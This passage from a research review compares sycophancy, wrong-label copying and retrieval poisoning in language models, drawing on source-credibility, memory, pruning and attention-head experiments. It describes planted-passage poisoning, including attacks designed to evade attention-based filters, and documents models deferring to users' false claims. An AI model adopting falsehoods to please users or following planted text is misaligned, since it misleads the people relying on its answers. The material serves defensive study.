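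There are other explanations for the pattern. The honest passages each held part of the answer, so a model had to draw on several of them, while a planted passage typically states a complete answer. A single honest passage that answered the whole question might attract as much attention and raise confidence as much. The attention could also be a result of the model's answer rather than its cause. Once a model has selected "Sydney", it may attend to "Sydney" in the passage while writing the word, whatever led it to that answer.

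Choudhary and colleagues, who use a similar signal to filter out suspicious passages, say they don't treat attention as a causal measure of influence. They found comparable traces from planted facts and planted instructions, which might suggest a shared mechanism. But their score averages attention over every head and layer. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so a change in one decision head would barely affect the average, and two attacks could produce the same average through different heads. The attacks they designed to avoid leaving the trace partly suppressed it and still succeeded up to 35% of the time.

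Researchers could test the causal claim with Sun and colleagues' attention patching. They would leave the false passage in the prompt, restore chosen heads' attention patterns from a clean run, and check whether the right answer returns. The planted passage would have to be the same length as the genuine one it replaced, so that each position in the clean pattern had a counterpart. A control passage that gave a complete, true answer would show how much of the collapse is specific to poisoning.

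## Does it matter who makes the claim and where it stands in the prompt?

The experiments on labels, opinions and passages used different models, questions and wrong answers, so they can't show whether a wrong answer such as "Sydney" influences a model more when it comes from a web page than when it comes from a user. Shapira and colleagues changed only the source of the wrong answer, which allows a fairer comparison.

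### One claim from several sources

They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when asked plainly. The wrong options were those Llama-3.3-70B had scored highest, and models would probably reject randomly chosen ones more often.

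The sources ranged from the user alone to several independent references that agreed. In most versions, the user's message reported the source's claim, but in one, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong option.

Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources changed far more than the user's own belief did, and the lookup tool was among the most influential. A third party with no credentials, such as a friend, had less influence than the user. When the user reported that a tool had returned the option, most models adopted it nearly as often as when they called the tool themselves. The kind of evidence said to support a claim therefore seems to matter more than whether the claim comes through the user or directly from a tool.

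*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models defer more to claims presented as expert opinion than to a user's view. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) showed models an earlier answer and attributed it to friends, human experts or other language models. The same answer influenced models much more when it was attributed to experts, whether it was right or wrong. When a human and another model disagreed, models that changed their answer usually sided with the human if the human was described as an expert, but with the other model if the human was described as a friend, so they did not favor human sources in general.

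In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models how often a source had been right in the past. The models adopted its answer more often at 90% than at 50%, and more often at 50% than at 20%. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this ought to make. Suppose a question has $k$ options, and a source that is right with probability $r$ spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones. Its endorsement of Sydney then multiplies the odds of Sydney against Canberra by

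$$\frac{r\,(k-1)}{1-r}$$

With ten options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a source's endorsement should multiply the odds of an option by 2.25 if the source is right 20% of the time, by 9 at 50% and by 81 at 90%. If a model starts with 90% on Canberra and 2% on Sydney, it favors Canberra by 45 to 1, so only the 90% source should change its answer by endorsing Sydney. Real mistakes tend to cluster on plausible options, so an endorsement of a plausible error is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

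Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal, not as a description of what models do. In their measurements of small open models, a user's unsupported wrong claim raised Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds for the claimed option by 5.59 on average, multiplying the odds by about 270. On a four-option question, Bayes' rule gives that factor only for a source that is right about 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because a model's probabilities may not be well calibrated, but it suggests that Llama gives a bare opinion far too much weight. A source described as reliable raised the log-odds by 6.49, only slightly more than the user did. The gap was larger in Qwen2.5-7B, where the user raised the log-odds by 16.37 and the reliable source by 24.97.

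Shapira and colleagues also gave the frontier models prompts in which the user and a source disagreed. For example, a professor might endorse one wrong option while the user believed another. They swapped the two options and varied the order of the statements, so that neither the options themselves nor their order could explain the result. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, often by a wide margin. If models deferred mainly to please the user, we would expect them to side with the user more often. The test isn't quite decisive, because a user who quotes a professor against their own view may want to know who is right.

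### Who will read the answer

A user both makes claims and usually reads the answer. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues gave models the user's wrong belief under two conditions. In one, the answer would go to the user, who could reply. In the other, it would go only to an independent grader. Both prompts told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

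This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, so Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer, whether the user could respond and what determined the score. They also added a second decision to the prompt, between RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way, so the better choice depended on the audience. In other versions SAFE was always better, to detect models that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the response. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it affected the decision.

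The near-zero difference is evidence against the explanation that a model works out that the user will read its answer and agrees to please them. Approval may still have played a part in training. If human raters rewarded answers that agreed with the user, a model could have learned to move towards any opinion a user states. The user was nearly always the reader in training, so the model could have learned this without learning to check who would see the answer. It would then still move towards the user's opinion when only a private grader would read the answer.

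The instruction that only correctness counts could also have hidden an effect, because it appeared in both conditions and may have reduced approval-seeking equally in each. A version without it would be closer to ordinary use, where nobody tells the model what determines its score.

### Models that yield to users also yield to sources

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to update, models that resist users should also resist other sources. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in two Claude models and two small open models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. These rates include accepted corrections as well as sycophancy, because on half of the questions the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source endorsed the right answer.

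The percentages fit rather well with the earlier alternative explanation, that Opus 5 is simply more resistant to changing its first answers. The user's rate is 78% of the source's rate for Opus 5 and 80% for Sonnet 5. If the answers that a user can change are a subset of those that a credible source can change, then a user's opinion was enough to change about four-fifths of the changeable answers in both models. The relative influence of users and sources would then be nearly the same in both models, even though the models differ greatly in how many answers a one-sentence claim can change. With only two models, the match could be a coincidence.

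Shapira and colleagues avoided some of this problem by altering individual models with anti-sycophancy system prompts or steering. The models then adopted claims from both users and sources less often, and the correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

The prompts mentioned only the user, yet deference to professors and textbooks also fell. This may not reflect a shared tendency, because in most of the source conditions the user reports what the professor or textbook says. A model told to treat the user's claims as hypotheses could reasonably doubt those reports too. The lookup tool is the exception. Its result doesn't pass through the user, so a separate correlation for that condition would be more informative than the pooled one.

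The older models in *ClashEval* didn't follow this pattern. Claude 3 Opus resisted false documents better than GPT-4o did, but followed correct ones about as often.

### What a user's own view adds

In Shapira and colleagues' test, unsupported claims had more influence when they came from the user than from a neutral third party. This suggests some deference specific to users, but a more ordinary explanation is that the user's own claim could be slightly better evidence. A user who says "I believe the answer is B" has at least considered the options and endorsed one, while a user who says "I asked a friend, and they said B" and then asks a model may well doubt the friend.

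The same doubt applies to a larger effect in older models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tested seven open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on MMLU. When a user stated a random wrong option as a belief, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates sycophancy because the test included questions whether or not the models could answer them, and a model guessing among four options would match the user a quarter of the time. The paper also compared prompts in which a user with a stated background says "I believe" with prompts that present a person with the same background using "they believe". The first-person prompts produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average.

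The user's stated expertise made almost no difference to agreement, which varied by at most 4.4% for any one model between beginners, intermediates and self-described experts. This seems to contradict the finding that experts and textbooks greatly influence frontier models. The difference may lie in whether the expert is the user or someone else, since a user's claim to expertise is easy to make and hard to check. Lower sensitivity to credibility in small models seems a less likely explanation, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, and in Shapira and colleagues' measurements it responded much more to a reliable source than to a user.

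Another reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the models don't represent expertise at all. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average internal vectors for beginners and experts were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. This is weak evidence that the representation is absent, because they mapped these vectors along the few directions in which the prompts differed most, and a small but usable signal about expertise could lie in another direction. A probe trained to identify the user's level of expertise would be a better test.

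Some effects are hard to explain as a response to evidence. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that casual feedback swayed models more readily than a formal critique, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. Shapira and colleagues tested statements of desire, such as a user saying they would be pleased if the answer were B, which give no evidence that B is correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, these changed 57.7% of answers, about the same as ordinary opinions and doubts (57.4%). In Qwen2.5-7B, they changed 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for opinions and doubts. The categories aren't perfectly matched, because the figures for opinions and doubts also include challenges that name no alternative answer.

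Both models may be trying to give users what they want, or any mention of an option may make them more likely to choose it. A LessWrong post, *towards a science of evals for sycophancy*, makes this distinction in tests of Mistral 7B on science questions and calls the second possibility repetition bias. It notes that a remedy could reduce sycophancy without reducing repetition bias. The distinction matters for the common-cause hypothesis because repetition bias resembles what an induction head does, while approval-seeking does not. A prompt that mentions Sydney without endorsing it, perhaps by saying that the user has a cousin there, could help separate the two explanations.

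### Memories of what a user said

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. A false belief stored this way has features of both sycophancy and retrieval poisoning. It comes from the user rather than an attacker, but it reaches the model as retrieved text, often in a conversation where the user hasn't raised the subject.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated dialogues in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a model a related question. The model saw either no earlier context, the full conversation, or short notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the misconception suggests.

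| Earlier context | Science and medicine | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The large effects are all in moral judgement, where a stored note about the user's values may seem relevant even though the scenarios have a widely agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similarly sharp rise there, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. On factual questions, the ones that count as factual sycophancy here, the rise is only a few points.

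Extracted notes may do more harm than whole conversations because they keep the user's claim and drop the reply. When the assistant had challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, the moral error rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. In science, replacing the conversation with extracted notes multiplied the error rate by 2.38 on average, and using a memory system's prompt wording multiplied it by 1.84.

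When the user's stored belief was right, memory systems corrected 72 to 87% of initially wrong moral answers and 38 to 43% of initially wrong science answers. Bensal and colleagues conclude that one mechanism produces both the corrections and the errors. The results are consistent with that view, but they cover only outputs, so two mechanisms that respond to the same memories would explain them equally well.

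*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a remembered falsehood, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, directly before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the memory suggested 52.3% of the time, but the wrong answers were plausible enough that it gave them 24.3% of the time without the memory.

Their main benchmark also includes memories that contain no claim about the answer. For instance, the memory may be that a user likes a certain city, and the question may ask for a country's capital. This is close to a test of repetition bias. On objective facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of following the memory was 18.67% with no memory, 32.67% with the full dialogue and between 32% and 43% with seven memory systems. If a user's fondness for Sydney makes a model more likely to call it the capital, the model can't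 be treating the memory as testimony. The model may be treating the memory as a hint about what the user would like to hear, or seeing the city's name may be enough to make that answer more likely.

Evidence in the same context didn't reliably outweigh a memory. When facts conflicted with a user's preference, as when a favourite laptop had worse specifications than a rival, Qwen3-8B followed the memory in 99.33% of cases with the full dialogue, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 40.33%. The frontier models in Shapira and colleagues' conflict test usually followed the source. The two tests differ in too many ways to explain the different results. For example, Shapira and colleagues' test uses exam questions, while the memory test includes recommendations, where a user's taste is normally relevant.

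*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on memory-induced sycophancy was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted an item as a failure if any one of three replies failed, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Under the three-reply rule, a rate of 59% is possible even if only about 26% of individual replies fail.

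None of the three benchmarks attributes the same stored sentence to different authors. A test could compare a note that reads "the user believes Sydney is the capital" with one that reads "a reference page gives Sydney as the capital", storing and retrieving both in the same way. Without such a comparison, memory studies show that a user's belief can mislead a model long after the conversation ends, but not whether the model treats the belief as an opinion or as a document.

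### What "nearby" could mean

A looser version of the common-cause hypothesis is that models give answers that match nearby text. "Nearby" could mean close to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, or close in content to the question. These meanings are easy to confuse, but they differ, since an induction head finds text to copy by matching content and can copy from far back in the prompt.

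There is some evidence that models favour an opinion more when it comes last. Ben Natan (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all favoured whichever answer came last, and agreed with the user more when the user's opinion was last. Kim and Khashabi found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they judged both answers together. However, the follow-up changes more than the position, since it also turns a comparison of two answers into a disagreement with the user.

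Other results don't fit a simple recency effect. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested older models with objections to their answers. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), the models agreed more with objections made in advance than with those made during the conversation. Shapira and colleagues tested claims both in the original question and in a follow-up. For the same question and wrong answer, the two effects were only moderately correlated (0.49), so many answers that change under one arrangement hold under the other.

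Small changes in a prompt's layout can also affect how models answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question, which made one model give in more often and another less often. One model's typical reply grew from one character to 284, enough to discuss the objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the order of answer options mostly had little effect, except in GPT-5-mini. That model leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its view freely, and towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

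Position matters less for retrieved passages than laboratory tests suggest. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) cites several studies in which models favoured information at the beginning of a prompt and sometimes at the end, and *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that these preferences change as prompts take up more of the context window. But *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found only a marginal effect in realistic systems. For over 60% of queries, the top ten passages included at least one highly distracting passage, so a favoured position helps misleading passages as well as useful ones. Arranging passages to suit a model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

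A demonstration's similarity to the test input has the clearest effect, since GPT-J copied labels from identical examples. The effect of position is harder to assess. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) isolates it by moving an unchanged block of demonstrations around the prompt, but it measures overall performance, not whether the model copies a wrong label.

None of these studies presents the same wrong answer as a label, an opinion and a passage and tests each in the same positions in the prompt, so they don't allow a matched comparison. Similarity to the question is even harder to match than position. A demonstration can resemble the question closely or hardly at all, but a user's opinion about the answer is always about the question, and a search system has already selected passages for their resemblance to it. So although similarity strongly affects label copying, no comparable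 effect has been measured for sycophancy or retrieval poisoning.

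## Do the three behaviours use the same internal components?

Even if models weigh claims from users, textbooks and tools by similar rules, they may use different internal parts for each source. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model they found a small set of weights that supports sycophancy, set those weights to zero, and measured what else changed.

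### Choosing which weights to remove

The search started from 512 prompts per model on which the model had given in to a user. In half of them the user endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half the user doubted the right option without proposing another. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the model's sycophantic answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the weight by $-w$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

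$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The weight's pruning score is the average of this quantity over the 512 prompts. For example, a hypothetical weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5 scores 0.1. Removing it should raise the loss by 0.1 and make the sycophantic answer about 10% less likely.

A weight with a high pruning score may also be needed for ordinary work. Shapira and colleagues therefore computed a preservation score on 512 other examples, half of them plain factual questions and half general instructions. This score averages the size of each predicted change, ignoring its sign, so that a weight's helpful effect on one answer doesn't cancel out its harmful effect on another. They protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores in each weight matrix, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest pruning scores across the model, about one weight in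 ten million. Neither the pruning examples nor the preservation examples included a claim from a professor, textbook or tool.

The formula scores each weight as if it were the only one removed, so it can miss weights that compensate for one another. This affects which weights the search selects but not the reported effects, which were measured by running the model with the selected weights set to zero.

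On new questions with the original wording, Llama changed its answer under pressure from a user 57.4% of the time. Targeted pruning cut that rate to 37.5%, while pruning the matched random weights left it at 57.4%. In Qwen, targeted pruning cut the rate from 51.3% to 29.4%, while random pruning cut it only to 50.8%.

### Users and textbooks lose influence together

The table shows how far each kind of claim moved the models' log-odds in the direction it encouraged, before and after targeted pruning.

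| Claim in the prompt | Llama: user | Llama: reliable source | Qwen: user | Qwen: reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Asserts the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

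In Llama, a user's false claim lost 35% of its effect and a reliable source's false claim lost 40%, although the search had used no examples with a source. Correct advice from either speaker lost about half of its effect. The weights therefore seem to help the model adopt an answer that someone asserts, whether the speaker is a user or a source and whether the answer is true or false. In Qwen, correct advice lost less than false claims did (30% against 42% for users), so the larger loss for correct advice may be specific to Llama.

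After pruning, the shift of 3.63 still multiplies the odds of the user's answer by about 38, compared with about 270 before, so much of the influence must come from other weights.

Most other abilities changed little. Llama's score went from 62.4% to 61.6% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 57.7% on MMLU. The largest loss on a knowledge test was Qwen's drop from 67.9% to 64.3% on MMLU. Flattery changed little too. Llama's average score for how positive its feedback was about arguments, poems and mathematics went from 49.4 to 49.9, and its tendency to validate users seeking advice barely changed. In these models, accepting a user's factual claim seems to have more in common with accepting a textbook's claim than with flattery.

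The link to retrieval poisoning is less direct. The "reliable sources" in this experiment were mostly single sentences in the prompt, such as "A reliable peer-reviewed reference states that the answer is B". A planted passage usually argues for a fact without naming an answer option, and it competes with other passages. Testing the pruned models on the altered documents from *ClashEval* would show whether they also resist false passages.

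### How many weights overlap

Shapira and colleagues also ran the search in the other direction. They used the same method and preservation examples but selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. They then counted how many of the 1,000 weights had also been selected in the sycophancy search.

| Comparison with the sycophancy weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
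|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy search repeated on new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Reliable sources, true and false claims | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Reliable sources, false claims only | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Factual recall, no claims in the prompt | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Even a repeat of the same search misses some weights, so the overlap with reliable sources is best judged against the top row. Dividing that overlap by the top-row figure gives 46% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. By this measure, a little under half of the weights the search reliably finds for sycophancy also support updating from sources. Restricting the sources to false claims hardly changes the figure, which again suggests that the shared weights aren't specific to errors.

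Two random sets of 1,000 weights would almost never share even one, so the overlap is not an accident, but it could have an explanation other than shared deference. Both searches used multiple-choice prompts in which a sentence picks out one of the options, whereas the recall control used open questions with no options and no claims. Some shared weights might copy a named option into the answer in any multiple-choice prompt. The preservation set only partly guards against this, because its plain questions don't single out an option. A better control would mention an option without endorsing it, or instruct the model to choose it.

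### Learning labels after pruning

The pruned models in this experiment could still learn nonsense labels from demonstrations, which is relevant to label copying. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and from 42% to 43% on news topics (AG News), with 100 queries in each test.

Differences this small are within the noise. With 100 queries, the standard error of a single measurement is about 3 points at 90% accuracy and 5 points at 42%. The film-review test can at least detect serious damage, because a steering method the study tried for comparison lowered Llama's accuracy on it from 90% to 67%. The other tests are less informative because the scores were closer to chance. Guessing would score 25% on the four news topics, so Llama's accuracy there had little room to fall. Qwen scored 62% on the film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, and 35% on the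 news topics, and its scores rose slightly after pruning. The evidence that pruning spares label learning therefore comes mostly from Llama's results on the film reviews.

That result suggests some separation. To label a new review "foo", a model probably has to find examples with the same sentiment and output their label, which is close to what a false induction head does. If pruning had disabled such heads in Llama, its accuracy on film reviews should have dropped.

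The task measures whether a model can learn a mapping, not whether it copies a wrong label from a similar example, so it doesn't settle the question. Every label was consistent with the others and each class had several examples, so a model could pass either by learning what "foo" meant or by repeating the label of the most similar review.

The task also doesn't require the model to override what it learned in pretraining, because a nonsense label such as "foo" doesn't contradict that knowledge the way labelling a beet "sport" does. Halawi and colleagues concluded from their test with the labels "A" and "B" that models don't treat wrong labels as just new names for the classes. If the pruned weights matter only when the prompt contradicts what the model already knows, the task with nonsense labels would not have used them.

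A simple test would be to give the pruned Llama demonstrations with wrong labels, including one nearly identical to the new input, and measure how often it repeats the label. Shapira and colleagues did not run this test, but if the common-cause hypothesis is right, copying should fall noticeably, as the influence of users did. Researchers could also disable the false induction heads in a model that has them and measure sycophancy, a test that Halawi and colleagues did not run.

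### Assertion and doubt

The pruning experiment treats two forms of pressure, assertion and doubt, as one behaviour, although Chen and colleagues found that they use largely different attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. If the two depend on separate mechanisms, the 1,000 weights may combine two sets.

In Llama, pruning removed 35% of the effect of a user's wrong assertion but only 11% of the effect of a user's doubt about a right answer. For reliable sources, the reductions were 40% and 13%. This fits the finding of separate heads and suggests that the search mostly found weights that handle assertions. This may be because the model's response to assertions depends on fewer weights with larger effects, which would rank higher in the search, while its response to doubt depends on many weights with small effects.

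Qwen shows no such split. Its reductions were 42% when a user asserted something wrong and 39% when a user doubted a right answer. Either assertion and doubt share weights in Qwen, or the search happened to find enough weights of both kinds. Chen and colleagues did not study Qwen, so there is no map of its heads to help choose between these explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by selecting one set of weights from assertions alone and another from doubts alone, then testing each set on the other form of pressure.

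The comparison with Chen and colleagues is also inexact. In the pruning study, users expressing doubt name the option they reject, as in "Option B just doesn't look right to me", and the log-odds come from prompts that include the doubt with the question. Chen and colleagues studied pushback that followed the model's answer and named no option. Pruning did reduce how often Llama changed its answer after follow-up pushback, from 84.7% to 48.6%, but that condition included users who named a wrong answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

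For Llama, the evidence that sycophancy shares weights with updating from sources mainly concerns assertions. Assertions are the most relevant form here because, like a wrong label or a planted passage, they supply a particular answer.

### The published circuits side by side

The studies that traced individual heads used different models and prompts, so the table can compare only the outlines of what they found.

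| Behaviour and model | What the heads read | What they write | Depth | What copies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying wrong labels, GPT-J (Halawi and colleagues) | Labels on examples of the same class | The label itself, at the final position | Late, from about layer 13 | The same heads |
| Following an opinion, Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | The answer the user prefers | Mostly a pointer to that answer, at the final position | Before layer 17, with effects from about layer 12 | Answer-retrieval heads, from layer 17 |
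| Giving in to pushback, Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Information about the model's first answer | A signal that appears to suppress that answer, at the final position | Before layer 17 | Not traced separately |
| Following an argument, Llama-3-8B (Sun and colleagues) | Keywords in the argument and nearby text | A change in the routing feature, at the answer options | Mostly several layers before layer 17 | A decision head in layer 17 |

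There is no row for a false fact in a retrieved page, because none of these studies traced one.

The clearest difference is that the label heads do in one step what the other circuits do in two. A false induction head finds a label and promotes it directly, whereas an opinion head passes on information that a later head uses to fetch the answer. Patching one kind of head into the other's role would probably fail, but testing this would require first finding both kinds in one model.

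The contrast between opinions and arguments may come from their position in the prompt, because only text placed before the answer options can affect how the model processes those options. In Llama-3-8B, jointly replacing the outputs of eight early attention heads at the options lowered the probability of the right answer by 60 points, closing 72% of the gap between a prompt that named the argument's target and one that didn't. Moving an opinion from after the options to before them would show whether position or the kind of text explains the difference.

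Similar depth is weak evidence of shared components. Halawi and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, accuracy starts to differ between prompts with right and wrong labels at layers 13 to 17, roughly the depth at which opinions take effect in Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3.1-8B also forms its answers around layer 17 when the prompt contains no misleading text, so many processes occur at that depth.

Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on prompt injections, which are commands planted in text that a model reads. As with wrong labels, answers read from earlier layers were better than the final ones. This could mean that wrong labels and prompt injections use the same late heads, but the same pattern would appear whenever the prompt overrides an answer the model had already begun to form.

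### Could opinion heads copy by meaning?

Chen and colleagues' induction test is the most direct comparison between sycophancy and the mechanism behind label copying. None of the opinion heads passed it. In Llama-3.1-8B, all ten opinion heads scored about zero on the copying measure. Five of the twenty opinion heads in Mistral and three of the twenty in Gemma attended to the token that an induction head would copy, but they didn't copy it.

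One objection is that concept-level heads would also fail the test, because it used random tokens. Opinion heads do have one property expected of concept-level heads, since they still work when the user describes hydrogen without naming it.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests counts against the objection. Feucht and colleagues found that moving the output of concept-level heads into another translation prompt carried the word's meaning with it. But when Chen and colleagues moved opinion heads' outputs between unrelated trivia questions, the answer transferred only about one-fifth as strongly as it did with an answer-retrieval head.

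The two tests differ enough to leave some doubt. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of many heads together, while Chen and colleagues patched one at a time. If several opinion heads each carry a small part of the meaning, it might show up only when they are patched together. The remaining fifth may also be real content. Scoring the opinion heads on the concept-copying test would be more conclusive.

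Copying by meaning is a more likely explanation of how persuasive arguments work. Sun and colleagues rewrote their arguments so that none named the answer it supported, for example by replacing "Herodotus" with "the Father of History". Llama-3-8B still chose the intended wrong answer 30.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the original arguments. The same decision head had the largest effect, and restoring only how it divided its attention among the options raised the probability of the right answer by 51 percentage points.

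Some component before the decision head must therefore connect "the Father of History" with the option "Herodotus". A concept-level head at the option's position could do this, and in label copying a similar head might connect a new review with a similar example. If the same heads made both connections, label copying and persuasion would share a component that matters for the strong form of the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that a literal match is unnecessary, but it doesn't show which kind of head makes the connection.

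### The heads around layer 17

The closest match between two published circuits is in their last step, at layer 17. Chen and colleagues describe their late heads as consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding, but neither study tested whether the heads are the same. The studies also used different model releases, so a matching layer number doesn't establish that they are. Running both sets of prompts through one model and comparing the rankings of its heads would answer the question.

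A match would be weak evidence of a shared weakness for wrong answers, because the decision head also helps the model change its answer when the change is right. Sun and colleagues tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenarios. Each question has an open version, where "cannot be determined" is correct, and a version with an added sentence that settles the answer. They inserted each head's output from the settled version into the open one.

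In Llama-3-8B, the decision head (head 24 of layer 17) again had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads, and inserting its output was enough to switch the model to the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. Inserting the output of the main decision head in Gemma-3-12B did so in 47.4% of cases. For the two decision heads in Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 6.0% and 1.4%, although both heads clearly moved the model towards the supported answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads have a broader role in choosing an option from context, and that persuasion exploits this role. Two behaviours could therefore share a decision head but depend on different components before it.

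In their rankings, three of the ten heads that mattered most when an argument changed Llama-3-8B's answer are in layers 14 and 15. When the pressure came from an instruction hidden in a web page, the top ten included those three and three more from layers 13 to 16. These may be opinion heads, since opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B act at the same depths. Restoring any one of the three shared heads after a persuasive argument raised the probability of the right answer by 6 to 9 points, compared with 47 points for the decision head.

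If some of these heads are opinion heads, the model would use some of the same components to process a user's opinion and text planted in a page before it selects an answer, as the strong form requires. These heads could equally just help the decision head, and Sun and colleagues group two of them with its auxiliary heads. Chen and colleagues' label-swapped control could distinguish these roles, because a head that only helps to select an option should also matter when no one has expressed an opinion.

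### A single direction between context and memory

The best candidate for one shared component may be a direction in the residual stream rather than an attention head. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines whether a model answers from its prompt or from its parametric knowledge. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", then asked for the capital of France, with an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. A model passed this item only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. Versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 fine-tuned on this task passed 85% to 95% of items.

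Because the two prompts differed only in the instruction, patching between them could isolate the choice of source. Minder and colleagues patched the output of attention layers at the final token to narrow down where the choice happens. They then found, in a single layer of each model, one direction that encodes it. If $u$ is a unit vector along such a direction and $x$ is the residual stream, one can set the stream's position along it to a chosen value $c$:

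$$x' = x + (c - u^\top x)\,u$$

Everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same. Suppose high values of $c$ favour answers from the context and low values favour answers from memory. Raising $c$ would then turn "Paris" into "London", and lowering it would turn "London" back into "Paris", without the researcher specifying either city.

The direction also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, including base models, and on prompts with no instruction about which source to use. The two kinds of answer were more clearly separated along this direction in models that did better on the task. Minder and colleagues suggest that a single subspace may be fundamental to how models choose between context and prior knowledge.

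This is close to the evidence the common-cause hypothesis requires, but the false statements tested were not attributed to a speaker. Some prompts included worked examples, but these showed the model how to follow the instruction and contained no wrong labels to copy. It is unknown whether "I believe the answer is Sydney" or a mislabelled demonstration moves a model along the same direction. Steering behaviour with a direction also doesn't prove that every misleading prompt works through it. If the direction governs all use of the prompt, finding that the three behaviours share it would support only the weak form of the hypothesis, because steering the model towards memory would block good corrections as well as bad ones.

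The direction suggests another explanation for the pruning experiment. The 1,000 weights may have helped push Llama towards its context, so that removing them made it rely more on memory. Claims from users and from sources would then lose influence together, whether true or false, as they did in the experiment. Llama could still learn the labels "foo" and "bar" because its memory contains no competing answer. In that case, the label result would not be evidence of a separate mechanism.

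Testing a pruned model on wrong labels would distinguish this reading from one in which the behaviours have separate mechanisms. If pruning moves a model towards memory, the model should copy wrong labels less on familiar inputs, where memory has a competing answer. If label copying has its own mechanism, the copying should continue at nearly the same rate. Llama-3.1-8B is a natural model to test because researchers have already found sycophancy weights in it and a context direction in its model family. They could measure where an opinion, a wrong label and a planted passage each put the model along that direction, then hold the model at the value it has when answering from memory and see which of the three still change the answer.

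## Where each tendency arises in training

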